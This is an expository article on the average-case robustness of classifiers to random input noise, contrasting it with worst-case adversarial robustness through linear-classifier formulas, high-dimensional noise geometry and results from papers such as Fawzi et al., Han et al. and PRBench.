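# Average-case robustness to random input noise, and why a linear classifier can appear infinitely robust

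## Classifiers, decision boundaries and random noise

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its average-case robustness at a given input is the probability that it still returns the right label after someone adds random noise to that input. Worst-case robustness, also called adversarial robustness, concerns the smallest change of any kind that would make the label wrong. The two can differ greatly for the same classifier at the same input, and the reason is easiest to see in linear classifiers.

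The question arose with the image-recognition networks of 2013 and 2014. Random noise seldom changed their labels, but researchers could change a label by adding a pattern too faint to see, computed from the network itself. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's answer from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3% by shifting every value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

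### Scores and the decision boundary

Most classifiers compute a numerical score for each label and return the label with the highest score. A linear classifier computes each score as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, works through a toy case with three labels and a four-pixel image whose brightnesses are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, and the constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 437.9. The same arithmetic with the other labels' weights and constants gives −96.8 for "cat" and 60.75 for "ship", so the classifier returns "dog". (The slide shows 61.95 for "ship", which leaves out that label's constant of −1.2.)

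The score gap is the score of the predicted label minus the score of another label. Here the predicted label is dog, and its score is 377.15 higher than the score for ship and 534.7 higher than the score for cat. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines one gap for every other label, so a classifier with ten labels has nine gaps at each input. A disturbance changes the prediction if it makes any of these gaps negative.

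The decision boundary between two labels is the set of inputs at which their scores are equal. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, count a perturbed input that lands exactly on the boundary as having changed label, so they don't need to refer to perturbations "just over" the boundary.

With only two labels a single gap is enough, and a linear classifier reduces to one function:

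f(x) = w·x + b

A linear classifier with two labels computes f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of d input coordinates, w is a list of d weights, and b is a constant. Each weight in w is the difference between the two labels' weights for that coordinate, and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. The classifier returns one label where f is positive and the other where f is negative, and the score gap at x is |f(x)|. The boundary is the set where f(x) = 0, which is a straight line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a flat surface of dimension d − 1 in d dimensions.

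### The distance to the boundary

A perturbation is a vector added to the input. Its length is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The boundary distance, m, is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

A linear classifier's boundary can be pictured as a horizontal line, with the input x as a dot above it and the vector w perpendicular to it. Moving x left or right doesn't change f, because w·r is zero for any horizontal step r. Only vertical movement changes f, and the shortest path to the boundary is straight down.

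The algebra follows the picture. Adding a perturbation r gives f(x + r) = f(x) + w·r, so reaching the boundary requires w·r = −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is never larger than ‖w‖ times ‖r‖, where the double bars denote length, and the two are equal only when r is parallel to w. So r must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖ long. The perturbation r = −f(x)w/‖w‖² has exactly that length and does reach the boundary. Therefore

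m = |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

The score gap must be divided by the length of w to give a distance, because multiplying w and b by ten makes every score gap ten times larger without changing any label or moving the boundary. A large score gap is therefore evidence of a distant boundary only if the length of w is known.

When there are several rival classes, each has its own flat boundary, and m is the distance to the nearest one. In the toy image the ship's boundary is about 142 brightness units away and the cat's about 149, so m is about 142. The smallest perturbation that reaches the ship's boundary would push three of the four pixels below zero, but pixel values in a stored image can't be negative. The definition ignores such limits, and so does nearly all of the theory built on it.

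A classifier can be accurate even when the images lie close to its decision boundary. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows this with square images that each contain one bright line, either vertical or horizontal. The paper adds a small amount a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtracts it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier that compares the sum of the pixels with a threshold then labels all of these images correctly, while ignoring the line's direction. The shortest perturbation that changes the label of a vertical-line image subtracts a from each pixel, so the distance to the boundary is a√d, where d is the number of pixels. If a is 0.1/√d, the distance is 0.1 whatever the size of the image. In a 50 by 50 image, each pixel then has to change by only 0.002, while the line's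 brightness is about 1.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, and no comparable formula gives m. Researchers instead search for short perturbations that change the label. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this when comparing networks with linear models. The length of any perturbation found this way is an upper bound on m, but a shorter one may exist.

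### Random noise in many dimensions

Isotropic noise is random noise that favours no direction. The standard kind is Gaussian noise, which adds to each coordinate an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. The probability density of the whole noise vector η is proportional to exp(−‖η‖²/2σ²), which depends only on the length of η, so rotating the noise does not change its distribution. Most other distributions do not give isotropic noise when each coordinate is drawn independently. For example, independent numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 fill a cube, which extends further towards its corners than along its axes.

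The squared length of such a vector is the sum of d squared coordinates, each of which averages σ², so the sum averages dσ² and the length is close to σ√d. The length varies surprisingly little. For σ = 1 and d = 3,072, the squared length has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √(2d), about 78. Squared lengths within one standard deviation of the mean correspond to lengths from about 54.7 to 56.1. *High-Dimensional Probability* (Vershynin, 2025) proves the general version, the "thin shell phenomenon", in which the typical length grows like √d as the dimension grows, while the shell containing nearly all the noise vectors keeps a constant thickness.

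The Gaussian density is highest at zero, but noise rarely lands near zero because there is so little volume there in high dimensions. Over 99% of the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 lies within 5/d of its surface, which Vershynin gives as an exercise to prove. With 3,072 dimensions, that layer is 0.0016 thick. As the radius grows, the density falls while the volume available at that radius increases, and the two effects balance at a radius of about σ√d.

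Some papers draw noise uniformly from a sphere instead of from a Gaussian, so that its length is fixed and only its direction is random. Fawzi and co-authors do this in their 2015 analysis, whereas Ford and colleagues and Han and colleagues use Gaussian noise. The choice makes little difference when d is large. A Gaussian vector divided by its own length is uniform on the sphere of radius 1, so the two kinds of noise have the same distribution of directions and differ only in length, which varies little for a Gaussian when d is large. Unlike noise on a sphere, Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so it can, very rarely, be arbitrarily long.

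If u is a vector of length 1 chosen before the noise is drawn, the noise moves the input along u by u₁η₁ + … + u_dη_d. Variances of independent terms add, so this component has variance σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. The component is also Gaussian, so about 68% of draws fall within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ, whichever direction u points and however many dimensions there are.

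The noise vector has length σ√d but extends only about σ along any direction fixed beforehand, because its total squared length, dσ², divides evenly on average among d perpendicular directions, leaving σ² for each. For σ = 0.1, Ford and colleagues give a typical length of about 0.17 in three dimensions and about 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions, with a component of about 0.1 along a fixed direction in both cases. A random vector in 3,072 dimensions usually lies within a degree or two of perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand.

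### Random and chosen perturbations

For a linear classifier, f(x + η) = f(x) + w·η, so only the component of the noise along w can affect the label. The rest moves the input parallel to the boundary. Noise of level σ therefore shifts f by about σ‖w‖, upward as often as downward. Someone who knows w can aim a perturbation of the same length, σ√d, straight at the boundary, which shifts f by σ√d‖w‖, or √d times as much. The same factor appears when calculating how much noise a classifier tolerates at a fixed failure rate.

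Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar comparison, but limited the change to each pixel instead of the total length of the change. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice changes every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that all the effects add. If the weights have average size a, this shifts f by εad, which grows as images get larger even though ε stays the same. If the signs are random, the effects mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is εa√d. For d = 3,072, the most damaging shift is 3,072εa, while the typical random shift is about 55εa.

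Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It misclassified 1.6% of images. After they moved each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction made an error more likely, it misclassified 99%.

They also observed that noise with mean zero has an expected product of zero with any fixed vector, and concluded that training on noisy images is an inefficient defence. The zero average shows only that noise does not systematically push inputs towards the boundary. A large push is unlikely because the product has a small spread, σ‖w‖ for noise of length σ√d. Their control experiments support the conclusion about training. An ordinarily trained neural network misclassified 89.4% of the images they had perturbed by this method. Adding random noise during training, with the same limit on each pixel, gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%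 depending on the kind of noise, but training on the chosen perturbations reduced the rate to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are extremely nonlinear, as others had speculated. In 2015, Fawzi and co-authors instead attributed the vulnerability to classifiers being too inflexible for the difficulty of their task. Under either explanation, the linear classifier is the natural place to start because its robustness can be calculated exactly.

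### The running example

From here on, the example is a linear classifier with two labels. Its inputs are colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. This is the format of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 images. The classifier labels the input x correctly, and we assume, as Ford and colleagues do, that the noise does not change the correct label. The distance from x to the boundary is m = 1. Rescaling w and b by the same positive factor does not move the boundary, so we can set ‖w‖ = 1, which makes the score gap at x equal to 1 as well.

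To see how large m is, suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1 and all the weights have the same magnitude. The shortest label-changing perturbation then changes each value by 1/√d, or 0.018, which is between four and five of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.018 changes the values by a similar amount and also has a total length of about 1, but it typically moves the input only about 1/55 of the distance to the boundary, either towards it or away from it. At any noise level σ, the signed score f(x + η) is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation σ.

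## The probability of keeping the right label at a given noise level

The label-keeping probability, p, is the probability that a classifier returns the same label after noise as before it. Han and colleagues define average-case robustness this way. If t is the label with the highest score at the input x, and η is random noise of level σ, then

p = P[ f_t(x + η) > f_i(x + η) for every other label i ].

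The failure probability is 1 − p. Each value of p applies to one classifier, one input and one noise distribution. Many papers, including Zhao's survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), call measures of this kind "probabilistic robustness".

A worst-case test at x only determines whether any allowed perturbation changes the label. Han and colleagues give an example of two correctly classified points that both fail this test. Around point A, 99% of the neighbouring inputs get the correct label, so a random perturbation rarely changes it, while around point B only 1% do, so a random perturbation almost always changes it. Average-case robustness captures this difference because it is the probability of keeping the correct label, p in their notation, whereas the worst-case test only shows whether p is below 1.

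That correspondence holds only when the noise stays inside the region that an attacker may search. Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so p is below 1 at every input if any other label occupies some volume, however distant. For the same reason, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, call the worst-case loss under Gaussian noise "not meaningful". A small exception is that p also equals 1 when the only nearby points with another label are isolated and have no volume, even though an attacker could still find them.

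Ordinary networks often resemble point A. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, tested a standard CIFAR-10 network with uniform random noise of radius 0.03. Images that the network had classified correctly kept their label with an average probability of 97.64%. The strongest attacks in the benchmark reduced the network's accuracy to 0%.

### The same label or the correct one

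Han and colleagues take t to be the predicted label, so p measures consistency. If the classifier mislabels the clean input, a high p means that noise rarely changes the wrong label. Alternatively, t can be the true label. The two definitions agree when the clean prediction is right. When it is wrong, the classifier can't both keep its label and give the correct one, so the probability of a correct label is at most 1 − p. With two labels it is exactly 1 − p, so a misclassified input with p = 0.98 gets the correct label 2% of the time.

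*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the true label, and counts a noisy input as a success only if that label's score is strictly higher than the score of every wrong label. The formula in the PRBench paper also uses the true label, but the explanation below it describes a prediction that "remains unchanged". The two definitions agree in practice, because the paper's metrics cover only inputs that the model classifies correctly without noise. The paper argues that a "robustly wrong" input has no meaningful robustness. In the running example the classifier labels x correctly, so p is the probability of a correct label under either definition.

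### The exact result for two labels

For a linear classifier with two labels, p has a simple formula. Suppose f(x) is positive. The label survives if f(x) + w·η is still positive, which means w·η > −f(x). Dividing both sides by σ‖w‖, the standard deviation of w·η, turns the left side into a standard normal variable, Z, and the right side into −m/σ, because m = f(x)/‖w‖. By symmetry the probability that Z exceeds −m/σ equals the probability that it falls below m/σ, so

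p = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The same argument with the signs reversed covers negative f(x). Han and colleagues credit earlier work with this two-label formula, including *PROVEN* (2018), a method for certifying networks under random noise.

The dimension d does not appear in the formula, because only the noise component towards the boundary counts. In the running example m = 1 and d = 3,072, which gives these values:

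| Noise level σ | Typical length of the noise | Label-keeping probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1 | 1 − 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ (approximately) |
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 0.99997 |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 55.4 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 110.9 | 0.691 |

At σ = 0.5 the noise is about 28 times longer than the shortest perturbation that changes the label, yet the classifier keeps the right label 97.7% of the time. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 is half the full range. Noise that strong would make most photographs unrecognisable, so it is generous to assume that the correct label stays the same.

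Since m/σ is positive, p always exceeds one half. A linear classifier with two labels therefore can't produce a point like B, where 99% of the neighbours have the other label. Such a point requires a curved boundary or more than two labels.

### Several labels

With more than two labels, noise can push the input across any of several boundaries. For each rival label i, let u_i be the predicted label's weights minus the rival's. The distance from the input to that rival's boundary is m_i, the score gap divided by ‖u_i‖, and the noise pushes the input across it with probability Φ(−m_i/σ). Adding these probabilities over all the rivals overstates the failure probability, because the sum counts noise that crosses two boundaries twice. Han and colleagues call this the "double counting" problem. The size of the overstatement depends on the angles between the boundaries.

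Their solution is to treat all the crossings together. Let z_i be the distance that the noise moves the input towards boundary i, in units of σ. Each z_i is a standard normal variable. For isotropic noise, the correlation between z_i and z_j is the cosine of the angle between u_i and u_j: 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. The label survives if z_i is below m_i/σ for every rival at once. With C labels there are C − 1 rivals, so

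p = Φ_R(m_1/σ, …, m_{C−1}/σ),

where R is the table of correlations and Φ_R is the joint cumulative distribution of C − 1 standard normal variables with those correlations. This is Lemma 1 in Han and colleagues' paper. (The proof there prints a union of the events "gap i stays positive", but the label survives only if every gap stays positive, so the correct symbol is an intersection.)

If the running example has a third label, a second rival whose boundary is also at distance 1, then at σ = 1 the noise crosses each boundary with probability 0.159. These two probabilities sum to 0.317. The true failure probability is that sum minus the probability of crossing both boundaries.

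| Angle between u₁ and u₂ | Probability of crossing both | Label-keeping probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| 60° | 0.063 | 0.745 |
| 90° | 0.025 | 0.708 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.683 |

At 0° the boundaries coincide, so the extra rival class makes no difference. At 180° the input sits midway between two parallel boundaries. A single noise vector can't cross both, so the sum of the two crossing probabilities is exact. The boundary distance m is 1 in every row, so a worst-case measurement would give the same result for all four classifiers.

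The angle between u₁ and u₂ is 60° if, for example, the three labels' weight vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to one another. The angle is less than 90° because u₁ and u₂ both contain the predicted label's weights. This overlap may help explain why Han and colleagues found strong correlations between boundaries in practice. If the u_i were all perpendicular, p would be the product of the separate values Φ(m_i/σ).

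In general Φ_R has no closed formula, so software estimates it by random sampling in C − 1 dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 9 dimensions instead of the input's 3,072. Two limits on p can be computed without sampling. It is at most Φ(m/σ) for the nearest boundary, and at least 1 minus the sum of the probabilities of crossing each boundary. In the three-label example, these limits are 0.841 and 0.683. Han and colleagues extend the formula to neural networks by replacing each score gap with a linear approximation.

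### Correlated and non-Gaussian noise

Noise in real images is often correlated. A flickering lamp, for instance, brightens or darkens all the pixels together. Gaussian noise of this kind has a covariance matrix, Σ, which lists the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The variance of w·η is then wᵀΣw instead of σ²‖w‖², and the two-label formula becomes

p = Φ( |f(x)| / √(wᵀΣw) ).

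With several labels, Σ changes the joint distribution of the crossings in the same way.

Correlation between the noise in different coordinates can change p greatly. Suppose the noise adds the same random number, with standard deviation 0.5, to all 3,072 colour values of the running example. If all the weights are equal, the shifts add up, w·η has a standard deviation of 27.7, and p falls from 0.977 to 0.514. If half the weights are positive and half negative, all of the same size, the shifts cancel exactly and p is 1. In both cases, the noise in each coordinate is as strong as in the isotropic case. A p measured with independent noise may therefore be a poor predictor of a classifier's robustness to changes in lighting.

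Whether the noise is Gaussian matters less if its coordinates are independent. The score shifts by w₁η₁ + … + w_dη_d, a sum of many independent terms, which is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Han and colleagues prove that their formula holds in the limit of many dimensions under Lyapunov's condition, which roughly means that no small group of terms dominates the sum.

Suppose the noise in each colour value is uniform with standard deviation 0.5, so it lies between −0.87 and 0.87. If all 3,072 weights are equal, the weighted sum of the noise is nearly Gaussian and p is again about 0.977. If the classifier uses only one colour value, the noise can never cover the distance of 1 to the boundary, so p is exactly 1. Even when the weights are evenly spread, the theorem limits only the absolute error in p, so the Gaussian approximation can be trusted for a failure probability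 of 2% but not for one in a million.

Comparisons between kinds of noise also need equal standard deviations. At a radius of 0.1, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that their standard network kept the correct label with an average probability of 61.7% under uniform noise, 44.2% under Gaussian noise and 43.2% under Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than Gaussian noise. The Gaussian and Laplace results are close, which fits the central limit argument. The probability is higher under uniform noise, probably because its standard deviation is smaller at the same nominal radius.

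### Average loss under noise

Three other quantities go by similar names. One is the average loss under noise, where a loss is a number that measures how poorly the classifier's output matches the true label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, its average is the probability of a wrong label. Most training instead uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the true label. The average cross-entropy can change while p stays the same.

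For two labels, cross-entropy is log(1 + e^−s), where s is the true label's score minus the other's. In the running example, its average at σ = 0.5 is about 0.34. Multiplying w and b by ten doesn't change any predicted labels, so p remains 0.977, but the average loss drops to about 0.06 because the classifier assigns higher probabilities to the same labels.

Rice and colleagues define a scale that runs from average loss to worst-case loss. They raise the loss to a power q, average it over the noise, and take the q-th root. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary average. Larger values of q give more weight to the noise vectors with the highest loss, and the result approaches the worst case as q grows without limit. For a loss of 0 or 1, the result is the failure probability raised to the power 1/q. At q = 1 this is how often the classifier fails. A failure probability of 0.023 gives 0.69 at q =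 10. For any failure probability above zero, the result approaches 1 as q increases, so in the limit it shows only whether the classifier can fail at all.

### Averages and thresholds over a dataset

The remaining two quantities are the mean of p over a dataset and the share of inputs whose p passes a threshold. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) use the second. They choose a tolerance ρ and report the share of inputs that get the correct label with probability at least 1 − ρ. They treat average loss as an alternative to this measure, although Han and colleagues describe their work as computing an average loss.

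Two classifiers can have the same mean p but differ greatly in how many inputs meet a given tolerance. If every input has p = 0.95, the mean is 0.95 and no input meets a tolerance of 1%. If 95% of inputs have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, the mean is still 0.95, but 95% of inputs meet the tolerance.

The choice changes rankings in practice. Robey and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in several ways, then drew 100 random perturbations per test image, each changing every colour value by up to 8/255. In the table, "PRL" is their method, which trains on the worst few per cent of random perturbations. "PGD" is a standard form of adversarial training, which trains on perturbations chosen to cause errors.

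| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Mean accuracy under noise | Share within 10% tolerance | Share within 1% tolerance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| PRL | 93.8% | 93.8% | 91.5% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

Ordinary training has a mean accuracy under noise seven percentage points higher than PGD's, but PGD scores three points higher at a tolerance of 1%. PRL scores highest on both measures of robustness to random noise, but slightly lower than ordinary training under attack.

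The score also depends on which images are counted. Robey and colleagues count all test images, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues count only those that the model classifies correctly without noise, and criticise the earlier code for including the others. By the second method, PGD scores 99.63% at a radius of 0.03 and ordinary training scores 97.64%. But the PGD model classifies only 83.83% of clean images correctly, against 94.85% for the ordinary one. Multiplying each model's score by its clean accuracy gives about 83.5% of all test images for PGD and 92.6% for ordinary training, ignoring any errors that noise corrects, so ordinary training now scores higher. The benchmark's conclusion that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" therefore applies to the images that a model already gets right, though the paper does list lower clean accuracy as a drawback.

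### How Bayes error limits the share

Some inputs, such as a blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog, have no certain label, so any fixed answer will sometimes be wrong. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. It equals the average, over inputs, of one minus the probability of the most likely label. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) derives the corresponding limit on the share of inputs that pass a robustness test. To pass, an input must get the correct label without noise and keep it under noise with probability at least 1 − κ, where κ is a tolerance below one half. This is slightly stricter than Robey and colleagues' measure, under which an input that gets the wrong label without noise can still pass if it nearly always gets the correct one with noise.

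Zhang and Sun show that the best classifier for this purpose gives each input the label it predicts most often for the input's noisy neighbours. A label that most neighbours don't share fails the consistency requirement, so choosing it can never help.

They then prove that the highest achievable share never falls as κ increases, and that it always lies between the highest achievable worst-case robust accuracy and the highest achievable plain accuracy. (The printed theorem has "min" where the argument needs "max".) The lower bound excludes every input that lies too close to a region with another label, while the upper bound falls short of 100% only by the Bayes error.

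In high dimensions, the limit can be close to plain accuracy. Under the best classifier, an input that passes the threshold also keeps its label against every perturbation within a smaller region. For noise that changes each coordinate by up to ε, Zhang and Sun give the size of that region as ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/d)). With κ = 0.1 and d = 3,072, this is about 0.0005ε, so tolerating failures for 10% of the noise makes the region that needs complete protection about 1,900 times smaller.

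Robey and colleagues found a similar effect in a simple model in which each of two labels produces a Gaussian cloud of inputs. They drew noise uniformly from a ball of fixed radius. For any tolerance above zero, the best linear classifier's error exceeds the Bayes error by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d, as the noise's component towards the boundary typically does when its total length is fixed. With zero tolerance, the gap doesn't shrink.

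Zhang and Sun also compared their limit with trained networks. On CIFAR-10, with κ = 0.1 and changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, the best network came within 0.2 percentage points of the estimated limit. On the other three datasets, the average gap was about 4 points. Replacing each prediction with a majority vote over 100 noisy copies raised the share for every network they tested, by 1.58 points on average. The limit is an estimate because computing it requires the probability of each label at each input, which a dataset with one label per image does not provide.

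## How much noise a classifier tolerates at a fixed failure rate

The formula p = Φ(m/σ) gives a probability for a given noise level. Several papers instead fix an acceptable failure probability, the threshold ε (1%, for example), and determine how large the noise can be before the classifier fails that often. This size is the noise radius. Because it is a length, researchers can compare it directly with the boundary distance m, and most of the theory concerns the ratio between the two.

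### Two definitions of the noise radius

Fawzi and colleagues (2015) draw noise uniformly from a sphere around the input and define the noise radius as the largest sphere radius at which the label changes with probability at most ε. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) allow any noise distribution. They multiply the random noise vector by a scale α and define the radius as the smallest α at which the label changes with probability at least ε. If the probability stays below ε at every scale, the radius is infinite.

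For a linear classifier with two labels, the failure probability rises with the size of the noise, so the definitions agree. They can disagree when the other label occupies a limited region. Suppose the input is a single number and the label differs from that of x only between 1 and 2 units to the right of x. Noise of fixed length moves x left or right with equal probability, so it changes the label half the time if its length is between 1 and 2, and never otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the 2018 definition gives a radius of 1, while the 2015 definition gives infinity because noise longer than 2 never changes the label.

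Fawzi and colleagues encountered infinite radii in practice. They didn't compute the radius for one family of curved classifiers, which often assign one label only to small regions of the input space and the other label to everything else.

### The formula for a linear classifier

Gaussian noise of level σ changes the label of a two-label linear classifier with probability Φ(−m/σ). Setting this equal to ε gives m/σ = Φ⁻¹(1−ε), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a standard normal variable is below 2.33 with probability 99%. The tolerated noise level is therefore m/Φ⁻¹(1−ε). Multiplying by √d turns it into a typical noise length:

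α = m√d / Φ⁻¹(1−ε), for ε below one half.

In the running example, with m = 1 and d = 3,072, this gives:

| Threshold ε | Φ⁻¹(1−ε) | Tolerated noise level σ | Noise radius α |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.21 | 11.7 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.32 | 17.9 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.43 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 43.2 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 3.95 | 219 |

Tightening the threshold from 1% to one in a million only halves the radius, because Gaussian tails thin out quickly. As ε approaches one half, the denominator approaches zero and the radius grows without limit.

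The factor √d appears because, as before, only about 1/√d of the noise's length points towards the boundary, and that part has to be comparable to m.

If the boundary distance m stays the same, the tolerated noise per pixel, σ, doesn't depend on the input dimension d. Ford and colleagues use the same formula in reverse, to infer the boundary distance from an error rate. If a linear classifier errs on 1% of noisy inputs at σ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away, whatever the dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, noise at this level is more than 20 times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

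### The 2015 theorem

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version for noise on a sphere, without the Gaussian approximation. Let m̄ be the boundary distance averaged over inputs and r̄ the average noise radius. For any linear two-label classifier and any ε below 1/12,

max(C₁√d, 1) · m̄ ≤ r̄ ≤ C̃₂ · m̄ ≤ C₂√d · m̄,

where C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/ε)), C̃₂ = 1/√(1 − (12ε)^(1/d)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12ε).

In the proof, the flat boundary cuts a cap off the sphere, and the cap's share of the surface is the failure probability. If t is the boundary distance divided by the sphere's radius, this share is at most 2exp(−t²d/2) and at least (1 − t²)^d/12. Setting each expression equal to ε and solving for the radius gives the theorem's two bounds. The second expression never exceeds 1/12, so it gives no upper bound on the radius for larger ε. The limit of 1/12 therefore comes from the method of proof, and the Gaussian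 formula works for any ε below one half.

At ε = 1%, the theorem bounds the running example's noise radius between 17.0 and 38.1, and the simpler upper bound replaces 38.1 with 59.1. The Gaussian formula gives 23.8. At ε = 0, the theorem gives a radius of exactly m, since noise on a smaller sphere can't reach the boundary. Gaussian noise can cross the boundary at any nonzero variance.

### Tests on handwritten digits and photographs

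Fawzi and colleagues tested the result on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a linear classifier to tell 4s from 5s, using 2,000 images scaled to length 1. For each training image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label. They then looked for the largest sphere on which at most 1% of 500 random perturbations changed the label.

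The average worst-case distance was 0.08 and the average noise radius was 0.97. With d = 784, the formula predicts 0.08 × 28/2.33, or 0.96. The agreement is a little less precise than it looks, because distances that round to 0.08 give predictions from 0.90 to 1.02.

The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. The classifier usually kept its label under random noise longer than this distance, but a deliberately chosen perturbation one ninth of this distance was enough to change the label.

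The paper also covers classifiers with quadratic and cubic boundaries, and a second task with CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. The last column applies the linear formula to all of them.

| Task | Boundary | Worst-case distance | Measured noise radius | Radius from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 4 or 5 | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 2.29 |
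| 4 or 5 | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| Airplane or automobile | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Airplane or automobile | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Airplane or automobile | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The formula's estimate is about 15% too high for the cubic digit classifier, more than rounding can explain. Either the boundary bends towards the inputs, or the search missed some shorter perturbations and so overstated the worst-case distance.

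### Sparse noise and rounding errors

Franceschi and colleagues extend the theorem to noise measured in other ways. For s ≥ 1, the ℓs length of a vector is the s-th root of the sum of its coordinates' absolute values, each raised to the power s (they write p for s). Setting s = 2 gives ordinary length, s = 1 gives the sum of the absolute values, and s = ∞ gives the largest of them. Noise drawn uniformly from all vectors up to a given ℓs length is sparse at s = 1, like white and black specks on a photograph. At s = ∞ it is an independent uniform error in every pixel, like rounding error.

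When the noise radius and the worst-case distance are both measured in ℓs length, the ratio of the first to the second for small enough ε is F = d^(1/s)‖w‖_s′/‖w‖, up to constants that depend only on ε. Here s′ satisfies 1/s + 1/s′ = 1, and ‖w‖_s′ is the ℓs′ length of w. At s = 2, F is √d.

The worst-case distance in the ℓs norm is |f(x)|/‖w‖_s′. Multiplying it by F cancels ‖w‖_s′ and leaves d^(1/s)·m, so apart from the constants, the noise radius depends on the weights only through m. Their remaining effect is on the worst-case distance.

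Two versions of the running example illustrate this for s = ∞ and ε = 1%. If all the weights are equal, the noise can change each colour value by up to 0.745, while an attacker needs to change each by only 0.018, so the ratio is 41. If the classifier uses a single colour value, the noise radius is 1.02 and the attacker needs a change of 1, so the classifier tolerates barely more random noise than adversarial change. For weights that point in a random direction, F is close to 0.80√d at s = ∞. At s = 1 it is close to √(2d ln d), or about 4√d for d = 3,072.

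### Noise aligned with the weights

For Gaussian noise with a covariance matrix Σ, Franceschi and colleagues scale Σ so that its variances sum to 1. The noise after multiplication by α then has a root-mean-square length of α. They prove that, for ε below 1/3,

ζ₁ · ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ ≤ α/m ≤ ζ₂ · ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖,

where α is now the noise radius, √Σ is the matrix whose square is Σ, ζ₁ = 1/√(2 ln(1/ε)) and ζ₂ = 1/√(1 − √(3ε)). At ε = 1% the constants are 0.33 and 1.10. The correlated-noise formula for p gives the exact constant, 1/Φ⁻¹(1−ε), which is 0.43.

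The square of ‖√Σ w‖/‖w‖ is the share of the noise variance that lies along w. For isotropic noise this share is 1/d, and the factor is √d. If the noise is aligned with w, the advantage disappears, as the running example shows at ε = 1%:

| Share of variance along w | Factor ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖ | Noise radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3,072 (isotropic) | 55.4 | 23.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.61 |
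| 100% | 1 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the noise radius is less than half the boundary distance. All the noise lies along one line, so its length varies widely, and 1% of draws move the input towards the boundary by more than 2.33 times the root-mean-square length.

Franceschi and colleagues show that the factor is usually close to √d if w points in a random direction and the variance is spread over many directions. Real noise need not meet either condition. The flickering lamp is an extreme case because all its variance lies in a single direction, which is the direction of w if all the weights are equal.

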